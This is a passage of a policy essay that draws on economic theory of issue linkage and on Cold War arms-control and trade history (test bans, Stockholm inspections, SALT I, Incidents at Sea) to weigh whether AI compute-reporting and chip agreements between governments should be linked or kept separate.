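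Linking two agreements can also destroy one that would have survived alone. If cheating on B gained 7 instead of 5, cheating on both would gain 9 and lose 8, so both agreements would collapse, even though A would have held by itself. Linkage also does not help when the two issues are alike and independent of each other. If cheating gains 5 on each, linkage doubles the gain to 10 and the loss to 8, so the gain still exceeds the loss. Conconi traces this result to Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, who proved it for firms that collude in several markets.

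The effect of linkage is more complicated when the value of one agreement depends on the other. Suppose that either agreement alone is worth 1.5 a round but the two together are worth only 2, because they are what economists call substitutes: each partly does the other's job. A government that loses one agreement gives up 0.5 a round, or 2 in total, which is too little to deter it if it could gain 3 by cheating on that agreement. A government that loses both gives up 8 in total, which is enough to deter it if it could gain 6 by cheating on both. Linkage here increases total deterrence as well as shifting it between agreements.

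The agreements could instead be complements, worth only 0.5 a round each but 2 together. The loss from ending one would then be 1.5 a round, or 6 in total, and the loss from ending both would be 8 in total. A government that could gain 5 from cheating on each would cheat on both, since 10 exceeds 8. But if a separate agency controlled each agreement and decided alone, it would compare a gain of 5 with a loss of 6 and comply. Spagnolo therefore suggests that governments delegate complementary issues to different independent agencies instead of linking them.

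Nuno Limão reached nearly the opposite result for trade and the environment. Conconi reports that in Limão's model, linkage can strengthen cooperation on both issues if they are complements, cross-border pollution is severe, and governments give little weight to industries that compete with imports. If the issues are independent, linkage strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. So the labels "substitute" and "complement" are a poor guide by themselves. A negotiator would need to know how each government's interests in the two issues interact, which is hard to estimate for compute reports and chips.

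All these calculations also assume that each side can tell whether the other has cheated. If the United States mistook an honest error in a compute report for deception, only the reporting would be at risk under separate agreements, but under linked ones both countries would also lose the chip trade. Since no government can yet independently verify another's compute figures, false alarms are a serious objection to linking agreements this way.

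### Linkage among many countries

When three or more governments negotiate, some can reach an agreement without the rest, which is impossible with only two. A rule that forces countries to take several agreements together changes which of them would want to go ahead without the others. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, distinguish linkage, in which countries are free to trade concessions across issues, from tie-in, a rule that forbids single-issue agreements.

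Conconi and Perroni apply the distinction to countries that trade with one another and share pollution. A country may want to stay out of a pollution treaty and still enjoy the cleaner air from other countries' cuts, while in trade, a group of countries may want to form a bloc and leave another country out. Under a tie-in rule, a country that refuses to cut pollution also loses the trade agreement. They find that the rule is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with those in trade, and when an outsider could otherwise benefit easily from other countries' cuts.

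If cutting pollution is expensive and outsiders gain little from other countries' efforts, a tie-in can break up an otherwise stable agreement among all the countries. A single country may then be both willing and able to stay out of everything. The tie-in also prevents the others from responding with a single-issue agreement, and the threat of that response might have kept the country in.

Some people propose the reverse rule, which forbids sanctions in one area for conduct in another. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, finds that this rule can weaken cooperation by removing a punishment. But it can also discourage countries from leaving a pollution treaty by making it harder for the remaining members to keep cooperating. A country has less reason to leave if its departure would end the treaty. Conconi concludes that no rule is best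 for every pair of issues.

Countries might disagree about whether to link two issues before they negotiate on either. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, model a vote on whether to link them. Linkage may persuade more countries to contribute to something that benefits everyone, but it may also drive some away from the other agreement. Suppose ten countries would join a club that shares AI safety research, and four of them would also report their training runs. If only countries that report may join the club, perhaps seven will do both, so reporting gains three members and the club loses three. The four original reporters may welcome the change if they value the extra reports more than the lost research partners. Of the other six, three take on a duty they did not want and three lose the research. They will vote for linkage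 only if the extra reports are worth more to them than avoiding that duty or keeping the research.

### Keeping issues apart

Ring-fencing an issue means keeping it separate so that disputes and bargains elsewhere do not affect it. Most theories of linkage suggest that governments should combine issues much more often than they do. One explanation is that packages are harder to negotiate. Henrik Horn and Petros Mavroidis give the example of two agreements, each with four possible combinations of policies. Negotiators must consider eight combinations if they handle the agreements separately, but sixteen if they handle them as a package. Specialists in one subject also know little about the other. The explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much these difficulties matter.

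Another explanation concerns what happens when an agreement disappoints. *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (2022), by Ngo Van Long and colleagues, assumes that two governments sign before they know how an agreement will turn out for them politically. Each later learns its own result, which the other cannot verify, and either complies or leaves. If the issues were signed as a package, a government that wants to leave one part must leave the whole package.

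In a simplified example, two governments consider two agreements. Each agreement will turn out to be worth either 3 or −1 to each government, with equal probability, and all the results are independent. If the agreements are separate, each survives only if it is worth 3 to both governments, which has a probability of one in four. Each government can therefore expect 0.75 from each agreement, or 1.5 in total.

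With a package, a government leaves only if both halves turn out badly, since one good half outweighs one bad one. Its four possible results are 6, 2, 2 and 0, which average 2.5. The other government has a three in four chance of staying, so the package is worth about 1.9. Linkage is better here because it stops governments from leaving when only one half turns out badly.

But if a bad result is worth −4, a bad half outweighs a good one, so each government stays only if both halves turn out well. The value of the package falls to about 0.4. The separate agreements are still worth 1.5, because a government can leave the bad one and keep the other.

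*The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's dissertation, extends this model to include shocks that affect both countries alike, such as a general turn towards protectionism. It finds that these shocks make linkage less attractive. If each agreement in the example turns out the same way for both governments, they will always want to leave the same one, so there is no point in binding either of them to it.

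| Invented case | Separate agreements | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Bad result worth −1, independent results | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Bad result worth −4, independent results | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Bad result worth −1, shared results | 3.0 | 2.5 |

AI could produce both kinds of shock. A serious accident might make every government value incident reports more, while a breakthrough by one country's developers might make only that country regret its promise to disclose training runs. If the regret is strong, the governments will be glad they kept incident reports in a separate agreement.

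In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) argue that governments that care about different issues have reason to merge the regimes for them when cooperation on one issue harms the other. The governments then have to weigh one aim against the other, and a common regime makes that easier. If cooperation on one issue helps the other, they can enjoy the benefit while keeping the regimes apart. Many scholars had assumed that any strong connection between two issues encourages a merger.

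The Montreal Protocol, for example, led manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties brought hydrofluorocarbons under the Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. By this reasoning, governments would have little reason to merge a compute agreement with an incident channel if the agreement merely produced useful data for the channel. They would have more reason to negotiate a compute agreement and a security agreement together if the compute reports exposed secrets they wanted the security agreement to protect.

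### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Signed treaties don't show which offers failed, so Paul Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, combined a standard database of alliance treaties with his own records of European alliance negotiations that ended without a treaty. He then used matching, a statistical method that compares negotiations in which someone offered trade concessions with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did.

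Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, found that from 1860 to 1945, an offer to add an economic element raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points. Poast counted each negotiation once, however many countries took part, because splitting a three-country negotiation into pairs would have counted it three times.

The result does not hold for every period. In *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, an article based on the same research, Poast (2013) found no positive effect of trade offers between 1815 and 1859, possibly because trade treaties became more valuable after Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier treaty in 1860 and other European governments followed with their own. If so, linkage depends on offering something the other side wants at the time.

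Poast (2013) also examined whether linked alliances last, in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, by studying buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought or are still fighting. Other countries hesitate to promise such states protection because they may soon have to provide it. The dissertation reports that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other allied buffer states, and that their allies less often broke the terms for their own advantage.

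This is the most direct evidence that linkage works, but matching can only account for differences the researcher measured. Governments may have offered trade when private conversations had already convinced them that an alliance was close, in which case the alliance would have formed without the offer. Allies also usually share an enemy, whereas the United States and China would each be negotiating with the country whose AI systems worry it most, and a concession on chips could strengthen that country.

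### Industry, farmers and the Uruguay Round

Linkage can also change who lobbies for an agreement at home. Farmers in Japan and Europe long resisted imports, and few organised groups lobbied against them. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that negotiating farm and industrial trade as a package gave industrial exporters a reason to lobby against farm barriers, because they would gain nothing unless those barriers fell too.

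*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), an earlier version, covers 156 US-Japan and 114 US-EU negotiations from 1970 to 1999, each on one farm product or group of products. Davis rated how strongly each negotiation linked agriculture to other issues, from 0 for talks on agriculture alone to 3. The Uruguay Round (1986–1994) scored 3 because countries had to accept nearly everything as a single package. The Tokyo Round (1973–1979) scored 2 because countries could pick from ten separate agreements at the end.

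Strong linkage raised the predicted probability of major liberalisation in Japan by about 70 percentage points compared with no linkage, with other factors held constant. A ruling that Japan had broken trade law raised it by 66 points, and the most severe American threats raised it by 38. Linkage also made liberalisation more likely in Europe, but such rulings made no significant difference to European policy.

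The history of the talks supports Davis's explanation. In 1990 Latin American governments walked out of the Brussels meeting and refused to negotiate on anything without a serious offer on agriculture. The next year Arthur Dunkel, who headed the trade organisation, put all the subjects into one draft. Japan's business federation promptly endorsed it and urged the government to be more flexible about farming. In 1993 Japan ended its ban on rice imports. At a 1998 meeting of Asia-Pacific governments, by contrast, each country could choose which sectors to open and when. Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its businesses said little.

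The size of the effect is more doubtful than its direction. About 21 of the Japanese cases come from the Uruguay Round, where a general rule turned import quotas into tariffs. Davis usually counts this change as major liberalisation, so one decision could appear many times in the data. The round also involved more countries and subjects than most other talks, although Davis's analysis accounts for whether several countries made the demand.

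Putting two subjects in one treaty does not necessarily link them. Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir compared 14 trade agreements signed by the European Union with 14 signed by the United States. Conconi reports that the European agreements contained almost four times as many provisions on issues outside the WTO's remit, such as labour and the environment, but many of these were not legally enforceable. If a treaty covered both chip licences and compute reporting, but the licences continued whether or not China filed its reports, Chinese chip buyers would have no reason to lobby for reporting.

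### Fissile material and weapons in space

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva shows how tying issues together can delay a narrow agreement for years. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. In March 1995 the Conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate one. But its members act by consensus, even on each year's programme of work, so a single government can prevent talks from starting.

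Before negotiating on fissile material, India and several other countries wanted progress on a timetable for nuclear disarmament. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Conference on Disarmament set up a committee on fissile material, but its mandate expired within weeks, when the annual session ended. From 1999, China would agree to restart the committee only if there were parallel negotiations about weapons in space. The United States was planning missile defences and would agree only to discuss space weapons, not to negotiate on them.

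China's demand was substantive as well as tactical. Its nuclear arsenal was small, and American defences, perhaps with parts in space, might one day stop most of its missiles. China could respond by building more warheads, but a ban on producing new fissile material would limit how many, so it had a reason to settle both issues together. For the United States, however, the package resembled the one with chip licences at −6, because the added issue would do more harm than the original agreement would do good.

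In 2003 China said it could accept discussions on space instead of negotiations. That concession might have restarted talks in 1999, but it was no longer enough because the American position was changing too. In 2004 the United States announced that it no longer believed anyone could verify a fissile material treaty effectively.

In May 2009 the Conference finally adopted a programme that combined negotiations on fissile material with discussions on space. Pakistan joined the consensus but then blocked the programme from going ahead, objecting that a ban on future production would leave India with a larger stock of material. The link to space therefore best explains the deadlock between 1999 and 2003. Other disputes came before and after those years, and the treaty might well have failed even without the link.

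The consensus rule made each of these demands far more damaging. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines avoided the rule by negotiating outside the Conference, and signed their treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and a ban on fissile material without them would leave out the largest nuclear arsenals.

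## What followed when arms control settled a narrow technical point first?

The fissile material talks produced no treaty, so they aren't evidence of what a signed narrow agreement leads to. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several, on points as limited as the size of an underground nuclear test or how warships should pass each other. Inspectors for a later treaty trained under one of these agreements, and the US Senate was so annoyed by another that it demanded different terms next time.

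### Nuclear tests move underground

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll released the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double what its designers had predicted. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public pressure to stop testing grew. Negotiations began the next year but stalled over inspection. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, the Soviet Union would allow three visits a year and the United States would accept no fewer than seven.

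In July 1963, negotiators of the partial test ban excluded most underground tests and agreed on the rest within ten days. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect tests from outside the other's territory. Its drafters tried to leave room for a broader ban. In the preamble, the parties say they seek an end to all tests, and under Article I the rule on underground explosions is "without prejudice" to a treaty that would ban those too.

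These promises had little effect for decades. Underground testing increased after the treaty (Gerber, 2023, *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*). The public had worried mainly about fallout, and by removing most of it, the treaty probably relieved some of the pressure for a full ban. In August 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed amending the treaty to make the ban complete. Enough other members supported them to force a conference in January 1991. But any amendment needed the votes of all three original parties, and the United States announced that it would block this one.

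### A limit of 150 kilotons

By 1974 the Soviet Union was pressing for a full ban on nuclear tests, while the United States resisted because of doubts about verification and the reliability of its own warheads. The two governments agreed instead to limit the power of underground tests. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007), recalling the talks from the Soviet side, writes that both countries had less need for very large tests because they had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads. They also wanted a treaty for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to sign at a summit that summer.

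Soviet agencies first wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The Soviet negotiators saw that this would require stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. They expected a single limit and left a blank in the text for the two leaders to fill in. An American official later said that the US military had asked for 600 kilotons, that the two foreign ministers had settled on 200, and that Nixon, at the Kremlin, then held out for 150. Timerbaev was not in the room, but he thinks this account is fairly reliable.

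The two governments therefore reached the figure of 150 kilotons by bargaining, and they used it again in 1976 in a companion treaty on "peaceful" explosions for digging canals or storing gas. The precedent seems to have acted as a focal point, but the matching limit also had a practical purpose, since a higher limit for peaceful explosions would have let either side disguise a large weapon test as an excavation.

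The 150-kiloton limit did constrain both countries. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, counts at least 24 Soviet tests above that level between 1972 and 1976. But the limit still allowed explosions about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974) also requires the parties to keep their tests to a minimum and continue negotiating towards an end to all of them.

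Measuring the limit turned out to be harder than agreeing on it. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of the shock it sends through the ground, with a formula of the form

m = a + b × log10(Y)

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock. Commonly published values are a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet test area, which has hard rock, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the softer rock of Nevada. With these values, a Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who converted that magnitude with the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

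American analysts corrected too little for the difference. Ifft reports that British seismologists, who allowed for it more fully, produced lower estimates, which other experts eventually accepted as more accurate. The negotiators had foreseen the problem and agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, and the US Senate would not ratify a treaty it thought nobody could verify. From 1976 to 1990, the two governments observed the limit without the information needed to confirm compliance.

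Timerbaev kept a 1985 list of 13 American and 8 Soviet inquiries about suspected breaches. The governments exchanged these quietly, but American officials also leaked accusations to newspapers. The weakly verified limit gave opponents of a full ban a new argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) recalls that many people had welcomed the treaty as the start of a process leading to a full ban, then discusses Soviet violations.

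### Did the threshold prepare the full ban or delay it?

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, suspended his country's nuclear tests for 18 months and called for a full ban. But he agreed to Ronald Reagan's alternative, in which the two governments would first solve the verification problems of the 1974 and 1976 treaties and then negotiate step by step towards limiting and eventually ending tests.

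The American delegation favoured CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole drilled near the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers calculate the yield from the wave's speed. To compare this with seismic methods, each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Nevada explosion was supposed to stay within 150 kilotons. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, said in a 2005 interview cited by Timerbaev that it had reached 180.

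New protocols followed on 1 June 1990. They required notice of every test and placed seismic stations in each country. They also allowed each side to use CORRTEX on the other's explosions above 50 kilotons and to send inspectors to those above 35. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after the first was signed.

People who see the threshold as preparation for the full ban stress this work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as groundwork for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Timerbaev says the later treaty used some of the same elements. For example, it provides for inspections and asks members to report large chemical explosions, partly to help experts calibrate their seismic stations. In 1974, the two countries had planned to use past tests for the same purpose.

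Yet CORRTEX, the main piece of equipment, did not carry over to the full test ban. It measures the size of an announced explosion at a disclosed location, while verifying a full ban requires detecting small, hidden explosions anywhere on Earth. For this, the 1996 treaty relies on a worldwide network that includes 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, according to the Arms Control Association. The idea dates back to a 1958 conference of experts, and an international group of seismologists had been developing it in Geneva since 1976. The two superpowers hardly used their own arrangements. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before testing stopped, and American inspectors monitored no Soviet ones.

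Others argue that the threshold made smaller tests legitimate and delayed the full ban. *Low Threshold Test Ban* (*International Security*, 1987) quotes a Reagan spokesman defending "some level of underground nuclear testing as permitted by existing treaties". In 1986 the Federation of American Scientists discussed proposals for a much lower limit and warned of considerable pressure to test just below it. A company planning a training run near a compute threshold would have the same incentive.

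The spokesman's reasoning weakens this argument. He said that the United States would need tests for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons, and an administration that believed this would have refused a full ban even without the 1974 treaty. The treaty also hadn't stopped Jimmy Carter from opening talks on a full ban with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977. At most, Reagan's sequence delayed negotiations on a full ban by four years, from 1986 to 1990, and only if he would otherwise have negotiated one in that time.

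Ifft recalls that the treaty had few friends in Washington. Supporters of testing feared it would lead to a full ban, while supporters of a ban feared it would be a distraction. He thinks both were partly right. But the decisive changes came from outside the treaty. As the Cold War ended, Gorbachev announced a new testing moratorium in 1991, and the US Congress imposed one in 1992. Negotiations on a full ban began in 1994 among dozens of countries, most of which had never been party to the threshold treaty.

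In 2026 the comprehensive ban is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and China has signed but not ratified. In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The 1974 treaty remains in force between the United States and Russia, so if either resumed testing, it would still be legally bound by the 150-kiloton limit that Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to.

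### From notice of exercises to inspection

The 1975 Helsinki Final Act resembles a compute reporting threshold more closely. In it, 35 countries promised to give notice of military exercises above a certain size, but they did not have to ask permission. Eleven years later, in Stockholm, the same countries agreed on stricter terms. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* includes a history that lets readers compare the two agreements.

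| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to report | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Encouraged | Compulsory above 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country |

Stockholm also barred governments from holding exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced them by November two calendar years earlier. Governments still needed nobody's consent, so this was not a licensing system.

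A country that suspected another of hiding an exercise could demand an inspection. The other country had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors had 48 hours to inspect by land or air. The host could keep them out of military installations and other sensitive places, but it could not refuse the visit unless it had already accepted its quota of inspections.

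In this case the later text clearly grew out of the earlier one. A follow-up meeting to Helsinki considered proposals for developing the 1975 measures further and gave the conference its mandate. The Helsinki Act thus provided both a list of measures to tighten and a series of meetings for tightening them.

Settling a narrow technical point first did not secure Soviet consent to inspection. For the first eighteen months in Stockholm, Soviet diplomats mainly wanted declarations of good intent, and they accepted inspection only in the late summer of 1986. The Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, told reporters that the agreement "never would have happened at all without the new leadership" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

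### How much of the later inspection came from Stockholm?

Three treaties with intrusive inspection followed within seven years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in July 1991, cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, banned chemical weapons worldwide. Stockholm preceded all three, but that alone does not show that it led to them.

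The timing suggests a common cause. In January 1986, months before the Stockholm concession, Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing nuclear weapons and said he would accept on-site inspection. That summer his government let a private group of American scientists install seismometers near Semipalatinsk. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes a stalemate in the INF negotiations from 1983 until Gorbachev came to power. The talks then stalled again over his insistence on linking them to American missile defence, a demand he dropped in February 1987.

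The INF Treaty copied little from the Stockholm agreement. Stockholm inspectors watched troops in open country and could be kept away from bases. INF inspectors entered missile bases, counted what they found, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned at short notice to check that none had reappeared. Up to 30 Americans could live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and examine departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

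Stockholm may still have helped as a trial. The former diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin writes that people saw it as a breakthrough in principle, although it allowed very few inspections. He adds that armed forces in several countries had resisted it, "not only in Moscow". American officers made the first inspection, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk, in August 1987. It passed without trouble, four months before the INF Treaty was signed. One would expect a cautious start like this from Downs and Jones's argument about reputation, but there is no sign that INF depended on it.

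The Soviet Union had already made a concession on inspection before Stockholm. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions allowed American observers to attend large group explosions, and Timerbaev calls its monitoring system completely new in international practice. Brezhnev's government accepted the system when it was still planning big excavation projects and wanted permission for them. Both countries then lost interest in such explosions, and the provisions went largely unused. Moscow evidently could accept foreign observers before Gorbachev if it gained enough in return, but the treaty opened no other sites to them.

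The evidence of carry-over from INF to START is much better. In 1988 the United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out INF, which the agency's history, *On-Site Inspections INF Treaty*, calls a "precedent-setting mission". The same agency later took on START, which provided for a dozen kinds of inspection, several modelled on INF's. START's negotiators also specified continuous monitoring at Votkinsk, where Americans had already been living for three years. Because the staff, procedures and even the post at the factory gate already existed, inspection under START was easier to organise and involved fewer unknowns. Here the capacity mechanism operated between two treaties on closely related weapons.

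The Chemical Weapons Convention owes less to the earlier treaties. Its inspection rules came mainly from its own long negotiations in Geneva, where in 1984 the United States had proposed inspections at short notice without a right of refusal. Western governments could propose strict inspections while they expected Moscow to refuse. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted compulsory inspections on request. American officials then began to worry more about their own military and commercial secrets, and in 1991 the United States argued for weaker terms. Under the final text, an inspected country can limit what inspectors see, and no member is publicly known to have requested such an inspection.

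The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection mostly because Gorbachev changed its policy. If he had not come to power, Helsinki's modest notification rules might have lasted unchanged for many more years. Once the policy had changed, earlier agreements influenced how inspectors worked and how quickly governments could send them.

### Unequal limits and the Jackson amendment

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) Interim Agreement. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. Each side could keep the launchers it already had or was building, which gave the Soviet Union a higher limit.

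| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The figure for Soviet land-based launchers is an American estimate, because the agreement gave no number for them. Each side could replace old launchers with new ones on submarines, up to 710 submarine launchers for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, without raising its total.

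The Nixon administration had good reasons to accept this as a temporary measure. The United States had no plans to build more launchers during those five years, whereas the Soviet Union was building quickly, so the freeze stopped only Soviet construction. The agreement also left out long-range bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, and American missiles had begun to carry several warheads each.

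The agreement's unequal limits looked much worse in a table. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, argued that the Senate should not let them become the basis of a permanent treaty. His amendment to the resolution approving the agreement urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972. The amendment was only a request, but the administration could hardly ignore it because a later treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

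In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed on equal totals for the next treaty. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, and could put multiple warheads on up to 1,320 of its missiles. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had also explored a deal with unequal numbers, in which the Soviet Union would have had more launchers and the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. Ford chose equal totals, which he could defend more easily in Congress.

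This is backlash, and the evidence for it is unusually good because the amendment was part of the resolution that approved the agreement, and its author said what he objected to. But the United States had already proposed a common ceiling in 1970, so it would probably have asked for equality anyway. The amendment ruled out the unequal trade that Kissinger had in mind, which might have been just as good for American security.

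The two sides reached a wider agreement despite the backlash. The Vladivostok terms covered bombers and multiple warheads, which the 1972 agreement had left out, and Brezhnev dropped his demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. But the two leaders reached equality partly by setting ceilings high enough to allow most of what each side planned to build, and Jackson criticised them for that too. The two countries signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never held one. START I later set equal ceilings again.

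The trouble began with counting one thing and leaving out others. Two governments could have the same trouble if they agreed on a different compute threshold for each country, perhaps to allow for differences in their chips. Legislators would compare the two numbers regardless of what experts said about the chips.

### Rules for warships that meet at sea

The day before the SALT I signing, US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed a less famous agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships had followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low near an American aircraft carrier.

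The Incidents at Sea Agreement prohibits simulated attacks on the other side's ships, throwing or firing objects towards them, and shining searchlights at their bridges. Commanders must keep well clear of ships they are watching and signal their intentions. Pilots must take great care when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, and must not perform aerobatics over the ships. Each government must warn sailors and pilots, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger them.

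The two navies also agreed to report incidents through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and to meet every year to discuss them. Naval officers ran these reviews with little publicity and could go through photographs and ships' logs together. The meetings continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the Pentagon cut back the social programme and the Soviet delegation cancelled its June visit. The navies still met later that year.

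In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. He attributed its success to the navies' shared interest, direct contact between professionals and the lack of publicity. It also helped that the agreement did not restrict the fleets' size, weapons or movements, so each navy could avoid collisions without giving up anything it wanted.

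This helps explain why the incidents agreement never grew into limits on navies. The United States needed its fleet to reach allies across two oceans, while the Soviet Union could reach most of its allies by land, so equal cuts would have hurt the Americans more. In 1977 and 1978 the two governments held wider talks on naval forces in the Indian Ocean. These talks began separately from the incidents agreement, and the United States suspended them after four rounds because of Soviet military support for Ethiopia. In the late 1980s Gorbachev proposed limits on naval activity, and the United States rejected most of them. By then the two sides had been holding successful meetings about incidents for at least thirteen years, but neither had changed its view of what its fleet was for.

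The agreement grew only slightly, even within its own subject. Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which the US Navy opposed. The two sides referred the question to a committee, which was to meet within six months, but they never agreed on any distances. In 1973 they did extend the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

By having naval officers run the reviews, the governments kept their other disputes out of the meetings. But this also meant that no one there had the authority to discuss fleet sizes. If diplomats had used the reviews to press for naval cuts, those disputes would probably have spread to the meetings, which might not have survived the early 1980s.

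Other governments nevertheless copied the agreement. Britain signed its own version with the Soviet Union in 1986, and at least seven other NATO members had done so by 1991. They reused the main rules, the signals and the annual meetings, much as Allee and Elsig found countries do with trade agreements. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union applied the same approach to their armies and air forces, with an agreement on accidental border crossings, dangerous use of lasers and interference with military communications. These later agreements covered more countries and subjects, but their duties were about as strict as the original's.

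The copies also varied in content. In 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about safety at sea and in the air, but did not adopt detailed rules like those of 1972. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. The two governments agreed on non-binding rules for such encounters only in 2014. Their AI incident channel of September 2026 also began as a way to communicate, without rules of conduct.

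The four cases had different outcomes, and only some of what followed came from the narrow agreement itself.

| Narrow agreement | What followed | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963, and 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | A full ban in 1996, still not in force | The end of the Cold War; the 1963 treaty had relieved public pressure, and the 1974 treaty added a little capacity |
| Inspection under the Stockholm Document, 1986 | Stricter inspection in three further treaties | Gorbachev's change of policy, then capacity carried over from INF to START |
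| Unequal launcher limits in SALT I, 1972 | Equal and broader limits agreed in 1974 | Backlash in the US Senate |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | No limits on navies, but many similar agreements | Ring-fencing kept it narrow; others copied its text and form |

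## How did thresholds in banking become worldwide rules?

Banking rules spread much further than the rules for warships. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a way to measure whether a bank could absorb its losses, and within ten years more than a hundred countries had similar rules. An older American rule requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 spread much less. But the international body that governments created to pursue drug money kept taking on new subjects, and its network now includes almost every country.

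### A method without a number

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital, roughly what shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators generally want banks to hold more capital than the banks would choose, because a bank with less capital can earn more on each dollar its shareholders invest. If one country raises its capital requirement alone, its banks may lose business to foreign rivals.

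The Cato Institute's *Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* says that American banks resisted higher capital requirements and Congress tied an increase to an international agreement. American regulators and the Bank of England reached an agreement after three months of talks. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presents this agreement as a response to growing demands from international banks for common rules.

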